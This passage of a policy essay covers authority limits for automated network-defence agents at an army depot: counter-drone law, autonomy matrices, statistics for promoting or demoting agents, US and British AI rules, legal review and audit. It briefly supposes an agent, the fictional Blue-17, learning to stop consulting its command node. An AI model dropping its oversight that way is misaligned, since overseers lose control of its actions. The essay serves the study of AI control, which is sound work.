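| Take over the controls | The ban on aircraft piracy, and possibly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
| Shoot it down | The ban on destroying aircraft, with a penalty of up to 20 years in prison |

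Section 130i of Title 10 of the U.S. Code removes most of these obstacles for the military. The Secretary of Defense may authorise military personnel and civilian employees with security duties to act against a drone that threatens a covered facility or asset, regardless of the aircraft piracy statute or anything in the federal criminal code. They may track the drone, intercept its control signals, warn its operator, disrupt or take over its controls, seize it, or use reasonable force to destroy it. Each action must be necessary to deal with the threat.

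The power covers only places in the United States and its territories that the Secretary has identified and that serve certain missions. Congress enacted it in December 2016 for nuclear deterrence, missile defence and national security space missions. A year later it added other missions, such as protecting the President, air defence, special operations and the storage of high-yield explosives. Congress also set a date when the power would expire for the added missions, and has since extended that date more than once.

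An ordinary supply depot would not have qualified under the 2017 list unless it supported one of those missions, for example by storing high-yield explosives. The depot's commander therefore needs a lawyer to confirm whether it qualifies before a drone arrives. A row for drones should name the mission that makes the depot a covered facility, and the row should lapse if the legal power lapses. A drone might also carry equipment for breaking into the depot's wireless network. Section 130i would allow action against the drone, but not against a server abroad that received the stolen data.

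### What Hegseth's memos changed

Section 130i doesn't override communications law the way it overrides the criminal code, so a military jammer still needs permission to transmit. The requirement is sensible because a jammer that stops a drone can also interfere with aircraft navigation or an ambulance's radio. But approvals can take a long time, and Hegseth has tried to speed them up.

*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo, dated 28 September and released on 2 October, that instructs officials to treat delay in handling counter-drone requests as an operational risk. The department's chief information officer had 30 days to review how the military requests radio spectrum. Officials must also create a single approval process that cuts the time to authorise tested systems from months to days or weeks. A joint task force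 on drones, JIATF-401, will keep technical data and hazard assessments for use in safety reviews.

Hegseth then issued a corrected version dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that senior officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. The correction mostly changed the provisions on legal review. It sends completed legal reviews to the department's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser, and removes a line about coordinating fielding reviews with a deputy general counsel.

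Recording the harm from delay is sensible, since officials who refuse requests rarely have to answer for what happens next. But the depot's formula also needs the harm from a mistaken action, and Vincent's reports don't mention any similar record of the risks of acting, such as a jammer disrupting a passing helicopter. Approvers who have to explain only their refusals will tend to approve requests.

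### Whether a person has to decide

| Rule or system | Could a weapon engage a target that no person has approved? |
|---|---|
| Weapons control status | Yes, if the weapon is in an automatic mode and the status allows the shot |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, after senior review or under an exemption |
| Section 130i | Not addressed; it gives the power to people and doesn't mention automation |
| Hegseth's 2026 memos | Not addressed in the published accounts, which concern how quickly officials approve equipment |

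In the first two rows, people decide in advance. Someone sets the status, writes the conditions and switches the mode on, and that person or a superior is accountable for the result.

In domestic operations, an automatic jammer might be lawful at a covered facility if an authorised official decided beforehand which drones posed a threat and a qualified person switched it on. An automatic gun would be harder to justify as "necessary" and "reasonable force" because it sends bullets or fragments past the drone and over people living nearby, whereas a jammer may only bring down a hobbyist's drone. No court appears to have decided whether an official can judge necessity in advance for a drone that no person has looked at. The military's detailed rules of engagement are not public.

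### What carries over to networks

The Patriot lesson about classification applies directly to network agents, whose limits depend on labels such as "workstation", "known malware" and "essential system". A wrong label can cause a forbidden action to be permitted. The decision point should get the label from a source that the detector can't change and, for serious actions, look for a second kind of evidence. A flight plan or a call to the Tornado's base could have exposed the Patriot's mistake, while a second Patriot radar with the same software might have repeated it.

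An aircraft that answers the electronic challenge correctly is very probably friendly, but on a network, an intruder who has stolen the clerk's password also gives the right answer. Applying "weapons free" literally to a network would let the agent act against everything except machines with valid credentials, which would spare the intruders who are hardest to find.

The time left to respond is also easier to measure for a missile than for a network intrusion. Radar can give the missile's distance and velocity, from which a ship's captain can tell that there are only five seconds left, too few for a person to decide. An alert about the depot's workstation might mean that an intruder will steal data in ten minutes, or that one arrived in March and has been waiting since. The case for automatic action on a network therefore rests on estimates of harm that could be badly wrong.

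Automated action is easier to justify on networks because it is easier to reverse. The depot can isolate workstations on alerts that are mostly false because a technician can reconnect each machine. No commander could tolerate that error rate with missiles. A "hold fire" order may destroy a missile in flight, but only within seconds, and nothing can undo a hit. The automatic modes of Phalanx and Patriot are therefore poor precedents for letting an agent shut down a login server on weak evidence. Commanders accept the risk of a deadly mistake in those modes because waiting could be just as deadly, but waiting to shut down the depot's server rarely carries that risk.

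Some network actions, such as disconnecting a fire alarm or a fuel pump's controller, can cause physical harm, as a missile can. They belong with the irreversible actions, even when the command only changes a firewall.

A missile battery such as Patriot also runs out of missiles, and reloading takes time. A software agent with a bad rule has no such physical limit and can isolate ten thousand computers as easily as ten, so the cap in the matrix has to provide one.

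Automated responses are much easier to test on a network than in air defence. An air force can't find out how often Patriot would hit friendly aircraft by letting it fire at them, and the batteries had only nine ballistic missiles to engage in the whole 2003 campaign. The depot could run its agent in advisory mode for a month and compare its recommendations with what analysts later found. It would then have a record of about 3,300 alerts, some 300 of them real, before letting the agent disconnect any machines.

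## How a matrix is documented, approved and reviewed

After a month in advisory mode, the depot would know a good deal about its agent before the agent disconnected anything. Someone would then have to decide what that evidence justified, sign for the decision, and reopen it when the facts changed. A matrix row such as "up to five workstations per incident" therefore needs a fuller record behind it, so that a duty analyst can see what the agent may currently do and an auditor can see, a year later, why an official thought it was safe.

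### The record for isolating workstations

The record below builds on the columns in Zeltser's *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (2026) and adds fields for legal authority and evidence. It also includes the daily cap that a row needs when the agent can open incidents itself. The dates and counts are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Isolate a workstation from the logistics network through the endpoint manager (a write, at the conditional level) |
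| Limits | At least a 4 per cent probability of attack; at most five workstations per incident and ten a day, counted across all copies of the agent; at least three loading-office workstations stay connected; no servers, medical equipment or safety equipment; the machine stays on and the agent erases nothing |
| Legal authority | The army's duty under FISMA to protect its systems, and its consent as owner of the machines |
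| Accountable official | Commander of the operations centre, by name and post; the authorizing official signs to accept the risk |
| Approval gate | No approval before isolation; the on-call lead gets a page and checks within 30 minutes; the incident response lead approves anything above the caps; the duty analyst approves reconnection |
| Remaining risk | Up to ten mistaken isolations a day, at about 2 hours of lost work each; more if the inventory describes a machine wrongly |
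| Evidence | One month in advisory mode, then 300 requests that analysts approved one at a time, none of which named the wrong machine or broke a limit; all from agent version 3.2 |
| Triggers for review | Two requests in a quarter that name the wrong machine or break a limit; fewer than 15 real attacks in the last 300 isolations; two late checks in a week; a new model, detector or tool; a change in the law or in orders |
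| Expiry | 09:00 on Monday 4 January 2027, 13 weeks after signature |

Some omissions from the record would cause trouble during the incident itself. If it described the action only as "contain the machine", the agent might shut the workstation down and clear its memory. If it set no limits, one faulty detection rule could isolate half the depot. If it didn't name who checks each isolation, the on-call lead and the duty analyst might each leave the check to the other.

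Other omissions would matter months later. If each row names the law it relies on, a lawyer can find the affected rows in minutes if the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lapses. Officers change posts every few years, so a record that gives a name but no post will soon name someone who has left. If a record gives neither, nobody has the power to renew the grant or the duty to explain a late convoy.

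After an incident, the entry for remaining risk shows whether the commander had accepted the harm in advance. The commander may have accepted that the agent could wrongly isolate eight workstations in a day, but if it isolated a server, which nobody had accepted, a safeguard must have failed. If the evidence is missing, the official who renews the grant can rely on little except an absence of complaints. Triggers let the official reopen the grant early, but only if someone notices the event. The expiry date covers cases that nobody notices, such as a grant that a commander issued for a two-week exercise and then forgot.

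### Promotion on a record of performance

Zeltser compares an agent to a medical resident, who earns independence by working under supervision. In Zeltser's sample row, an analyst approves every isolation until the agent's isolations have been accurate for a full quarter. The accountable person may then promote the agent to the conditional level. Only the accountable person can promote an agent, however good its record. Two false isolations in a quarter are the signal to return the agent to the supervised level.

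Applied literally, this rule would demote the depot's agent within about an hour, because ten of every eleven alerts there are false and the matrix row permits isolation anyway. Faulty requests, which name the wrong machine or break a limit, are evidence about the agent. The depot therefore has to count them separately from isolations that follow false alerts, which are mostly evidence about the detector.

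For false alerts, the record uses the share of isolations that turn out to involve real attacks, instead of a count. At the present 9 per cent, about 27 of every 300 isolations should be real attacks. At 4 per cent, where isolating first stops being worthwhile, only about 12 would be. A trigger set at "fewer than 15 real attacks in 300 isolations" would detect a fall to 4 per cent about three times in four. If the share were still 9 per cent, the trigger would go off by chance less than one time in a hundred.

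### How many correct actions are enough

Suppose each request has the same probability e of being faulty, independently of the others. The chance of n requests without a fault is (1 − e)ⁿ. To find the highest fault rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for e:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 300 requests, e is just under 1 per cent. The depot's record therefore supports the claim "below about 1 per cent" at 95 per cent confidence, because an agent with a higher fault rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 requests without a fault. The record doesn't support "below 0.5 per cent", because an agent with exactly that rate would have more than a 20 per cent chance of doing the same.

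| Claimed fault rate | Requests needed if none is faulty | Requests needed if one is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

At ten requests a day, the depot would have enough requests to support the 1 per cent claim in a month and the 0.1 per cent claim in about ten months. A quarter without errors is much weaker evidence on a quiet network, where an agent that made only 12 requests, all correct, could still have a fault rate as high as 22 per cent. Promotion should therefore depend on the number of actions rather than the time elapsed.

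An agent can't earn authority over rare actions this way, because nobody will let it practise shutting down the login server 59 times to support even a 5 per cent claim. An official who wanted to automate the shutdown would have to rely on simulations, which are weaker evidence.

Repeated reviews can also make an agent look better than it is. An agent with a 1 per cent fault rate that makes 100 requests a quarter has a 37 per cent chance of getting through any one quarter without a fault, but an 84 per cent chance of doing so at least once in a year. A commander who promotes the agent after its first fault-free quarter will therefore probably promote it within the year, even if it has not improved. The count should include every request since the current version started work.

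The calculation also assumes that the requests are independent and that reviewers catch every fault. If one malware outbreak produced 200 of the 300 requests, those 200 are closer to one test than to 200. If reviewers catch half of the faults, a record with no known faults supports only the claim that the fault rate is below about 2 per cent.

### Demotion, new models and expiry

After an analyst reconnects a wrongly isolated machine, the agent can still repeat the mistake unless demotion reduces its authority. After two faulty requests in a quarter, the depot's row in the matrix returns to the supervised level and the commander records the reason.

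The number of faults that triggers demotion should depend on how often the agent acts. The depot's agent makes about 900 requests a quarter, so even with a fault rate of 0.1 per cent, it would reach the two-fault trigger by chance in nearly one out of every four quarters. That is tolerable, because demotion mainly takes up analysts' time. On a network with 90,000 requests a quarter, the same trigger would keep even a very good agent permanently under supervision.

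Under Zeltser's scheme, a significant change of model also means the grant must be reviewed again, because the agent earned its authority with the old model. At the depot, the 300 clean requests are evidence only about version 3.2. A supplier could change a commercial model without telling the army. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, requires national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

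The depot should also record the versions of detectors, tools and instructions an agent uses, because changing any of these can alter its behaviour as much as a new model can. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes a similar instruction, which took effect on 8 September and requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. The instruction does not cover agents that respond to attacks, but the depot could copy the practice.

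The depot can test a new version by running it on the 3,300 alerts saved from the month in advisory mode and examining each case where its result differs from the old version's. This test won't show how the new version behaves once its actions start to change the network, so a supervised period should follow.

When a row expires, grants above the supervised level drop to supervised until the accountable person renews them. The agent keeps working, but a person has to approve each action it used to take alone. Zeltser intends this to be a nuisance, so that the accountable person promptly renews, revises or withdraws the grant. At the depot, leaving an alert for an hour causes 4.5 hours of expected harm, compared with 1.8 for isolating the machine at once. With ten isolations a day, the depot would lose about 27 more hours of work daily during a lapse, enough to get the commander's attention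 without endangering the network. The row expires on a Monday morning so that a full shift is there to handle the approvals.

Zeltser applies the fallback to reading as well, which would work badly here. If the agent made 20 log queries for each of 110 daily alerts, analysts would suddenly have 2,200 queries a day to approve. The depot should put routine log queries in a separate row with a different expiry date.

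### Five metrics and a survey

Zeltser proposes five metrics for whether a matrix works in practice. The examples in the right-hand column are for the depot.

| Metric | A worrying result |
|---|---|
| Overdue renewals | It is February, nobody has reviewed the row that expired on 4 January, and the agent may still be acting alone |
| Time from a trigger to an enforced change | The second faulty request came on Tuesday, and on Friday the agent can still isolate machines alone |
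| Renewals without evidence | The commander signs for another 13 weeks and leaves the evidence field blank |
| Drift between the record and the tools | The record allows five isolations per incident, but the decision point allows fifty |
| Incidents traced to a grant | A convoy leaves late because of isolations that the row allowed |

Zeltser considers a lag of days between a trigger and the change to a grant tolerable in some cases. But an agent that performs ten isolations a day would perform 30 more during a three-day lag, when it should already be under supervision, so the decision point should lower its grant automatically. To find drift, the matrix's owner checks a sample of rows against the tools. If 4 of 40 rows are wrong, a random sample of 10 has a 70 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

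The first four metrics measure whether people maintain the matrix. A centre could do well on all of them while its agent missed half the attacks, so the depot also needs to track how many real attacks the agent catches and how many of its isolations follow false alerts. Few organisations seem to do this. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), only 25 per cent of security practitioners reported tracking the share of real threats their AI caught, and 17 per cent formally tracked its false-positive rate.

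The same survey found that 41 per cent of organisations use generative AI for security tasks under strict policy, while 39 per cent use it informally with no policy. Another 13 per cent would like to use it but don't yet. The tasks included analysing logs and writing code, so not all of the 39 per cent necessarily let agents act without rules. Half of the senior leaders reported a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36 per cent of practitioners, which suggests that policies don't always reach the people who do the work.

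These figures are weak evidence about armed forces. According to SANS Institute (2026), the survey covered 536 practitioners and 57 leaders, and its 14 sponsors included Microsoft, Google and several security vendors. All the practitioners came from organisations that already used AI or planned to, and only 8 per cent worked in government.

### Which official rules require a record

No public rule requires exactly the record above, but several require parts of it.

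| Rule | Would it require a record for the depot's agent? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | A full assessment only if the use is "high-impact" and the network isn't a national security system | In force |
| US policy on AI in national security systems | Unknown | Due by 3 September; no text appears to be public |
| Pentagon authorisation rules | Yes, for the system, but not for each action | A new scheme is replacing an older one |
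| Britain's JSP 936 | Yes, for a British depot | Published in November 2024 and apparently still current |
| EU AI Act | No, if the agent serves only military, defence or national security purposes | The exclusion has applied since February 2025 |

The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) sets the general rules for federal agencies' use of AI. It covers AI agents but not playbooks, because its definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules people wrote. It also doesn't cover AI used as part of a national security system. An unclassified supply network may not count as one, so the army's lawyers need to settle that question before anyone decides which rules apply.

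Where M-25-21 applies, its strictest requirements cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Isolating a clerk's workstation probably doesn't qualify, but disconnecting a fire alarm might. Reading mail might also qualify if it led to action against the clerk. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, officials must presume that active defence is high-impact if it could seriously injure people, and must explain in writing if they think otherwise.

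For high-impact uses, the agency must test the AI beforehand and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible harms, the costs and the schedule for reassessment. The official who accepts the risk signs it. Someone in the agency who didn't work on the AI must also review the assessment, and the signing official receives the reviewer's comments. The depot's record has no field for an independent review and should have one, because the team that built the agent has an incentive to interpret its record favourably.

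An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, but must justify the waiver in writing, recertify it every year and report it to the budget office within 30 days. Limited pilots are exempt if the same officer certifies them. The memorandum also allows for automated safety mechanisms that may have to act before a person can approve the action, provided the agency has decided how to oversee them. This gives a civilian agency some official support for a standing grant of authority.

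**National security systems.** NSPM-11 rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security and its related guidance. The White House gave the budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security standards for those systems, 90 days to write a replacement policy with reporting requirements. It asked them to follow M-25-21 where appropriate. Until that policy is public, outsiders can't tell whether an agent on a classified network needs an impact assessment. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 supports civil liberties in name only.

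A second memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), covers the security of the same networks. SecurityWeek reports that agencies must keep an inventory of their national security systems, update it annually and make it available to the NSA's director. HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* reports that the director will also regularly assess agencies' security. Such an inventory would list the logistics network, but not what its agent may do there.

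A Pentagon authorizing official approves a military system based on a security plan, an assessment of its controls and a list of known weaknesses. Under the older Risk Management Framework, the approval typically lasts up to three years. With continuous authorisation, which the Pentagon has allowed since 2022, the official relies on constant monitoring instead of periodic renewal. In September 2025 the department announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which centres on continuous monitoring and automation and covers a system's design, building, testing, onboarding and operation.

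The construct didn't immediately replace the older Risk Management Framework. The Pentagon's chart of cybersecurity policies, which the information centre CSIAC distributes, still listed the framework's instruction on 4 November 2025. Anyone who cites either scheme in a record should first check which one governs the system.

Continuous authorisation suits an agent better than a three-year approval because an agent can change in a week. But the monitoring mostly checks security controls, such as whether the decision point is running and up to date. Those checks can all pass while the agent keeps choosing the wrong workstations, so the depot would also have to show the authorizing official its count of faulty requests. OMB likewise treats accepting the risk of an AI use as separate from authorising the system.

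**JSP 936** is the directive on dependable AI that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI from design to retirement and requires teams to assess and record ethical risks. Each major part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. The directive is policy and not law, so breaking it wouldn't make an isolation unlawful, but a British auditor can test against it.

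The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds or runs them. If a ministry later used the depot's agent to protect a civilian hospital as well, the exclusion would no longer cover it. The Act's strictest rules might still not apply to the agent, because they cover safety components of critical infrastructure, and the Act's preamble says that components used solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components.

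### Legal review of weapons and cyber tools

An agent that acts against an enemy's computers may need a different kind of approval, a legal review of the kind required for new weapons. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain and Japan are parties to the protocol. The United States isn't, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974, and each service has its own rules for carrying them out.

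The US Air Force extended these reviews to cyber capabilities in a 2011 instruction, since merged into a broader one on the law of war. The 2011 instruction covered software intended to disrupt, degrade or destroy an adversary's computers or data, but not tools that only gain access to collect information. By that definition, the agent that isolates the depot's own workstation needs no weapons review. An agent that disabled the foreign server would need one if the server belonged to an adversary, but not if it only accessed the server to collect information, although that operation would still need approval.

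A weapons review works best when the weapon stays the same. A lawyer can study a missile's warhead, guidance and intended use, and the conclusion applies to every missile of that model. An agent that chooses its own steps may reach a target by a route the lawyer never considered, and its next version may choose differently. Directive 3000.09 requires a new review when the changes to an autonomous weapon are large enough, but it does not cover cyber capabilities.

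One safe but slow option is to freeze the version of the model that the lawyer reviewed. If each review takes three months and the supplier replaces the model every two, the military is always using an old model or an unreviewed one. An agent that keeps notes on past missions can also change its behaviour while the model stays frozen. The fictional Blue-17, for example, might have learned, with no change of version number, to stop asking its command node for instructions.

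The lawyer could instead review the limits that the decision point enforces, such as a list of permitted targets and effects. Those limits are enforced by ordinary code, which doesn't change when the model does, so this part of the review would still be valid after a model update. This approach works better for simple limits, but a list can't show whether a particular server has become civilian since someone approved it. If the agent makes that judgement, the lawyer has to review how well it does so, and each new version needs new tests.

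### Inspectors, auditors and legislatures

The people who run an agent also write most of the evidence about it, so someone outside the chain of command should check their work. An auditor could compare the isolation record with the tickets, then request approval for isolating a sixth workstation on a test network and check whether the decision point denies it.

FISMA already requires an independent evaluation of each agency's security programme every year. The evaluator is usually either an outside auditor or the agency's inspector general, who audits and investigates the agency from within. The agency head chooses who evaluates national security systems. The Defense Department's inspector general has wide access to records, but the secretary can block an audit that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence, and Congress must then be told. The Government Accountability Office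 audits for Congress, and Britain's National Audit Office does similar work for Parliament.

Auditors would have few agreed tests to apply. Bromiley reports that 54 per cent of practitioners see no established framework for auditing AI. NSPM-11 set a 120-day deadline for standard methods of testing national security AI. The White House required publication only "where appropriate", so auditors may be the only outsiders who see the methods.

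Legislatures can demand answers that auditors can't, but they hear little about routine defence. The US requirement to notify Congress of sensitive cyber operations doesn't apply when the army isolates its own workstations, even if it isolates ten thousand. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* argues that Congress should write the memorandum's accountability measures into law and fund independent evaluation. Legislation would help because a later president can rescind a memorandum, and NSPM-11 itself rescinded an earlier one.

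Suppliers have sometimes provided another outside check by refusing certain uses of their models. The Pentagon now wants contracts to allow "any lawful use". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in early 2026 after the company refused to remove safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Suppliers are a poor substitute for a legislature, since nobody elected them and they can't see most operations. But if contracts remove their limits, oversight depends more on the government's own records and on who may inspect them.

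### What to publish and what to keep secret

A published matrix would help an attacker. Someone who knew the expiry date could attack while the analysts were approving everything by hand, and someone who knew the cap could use it up with false alarms before attacking.

Keeping the cap secret delays this attack but doesn't stop it. An intruder could plant signs of infection on one machine after another and watch which ones disappear from the network. The sixth would stay connected, revealing that the cap is five. Every isolation pages the on-call lead, though, so the intruder can't find the cap this way without alerting the lead. The intruder might also find the matrix, because the army probably keeps a copy on the network it is defending. The commander should therefore assume that an enemy will eventually read the matrix, and check whether each row would still be safe. Cryptographers have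 followed a similar principle since the nineteenth century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. Any reader could spot the wrong threshold in the scikit-learn documentation because the page was public. Only an army's own staff could catch the same error in a secret matrix, and they might be the people who made it.

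The fields of a record don't all need the same protection, so a government could divide them.

| Information | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| Kinds of action the agent may take alone, the accountable posts, and the legal authority | The public |
| Number of actions, faulty requests and mistaken isolations each year | The public, with a delay |
| Test results, incident reports and the reasons for each grant | Cleared auditors and legislators |
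| Exact caps, confidence thresholds and lists of essential machines | Cleared auditors and the staff who need them |

The yearly counts would be the most valuable item to publish. With a count of actions, outsiders could judge Lieutenant General Eubank's statement that none of Army Cyber Command's agents had strayed. If the agents had taken 30,000 actions and someone had checked them all, the statement would support a rate of straying below 0.01 per cent. An attacker would learn very little from the total.
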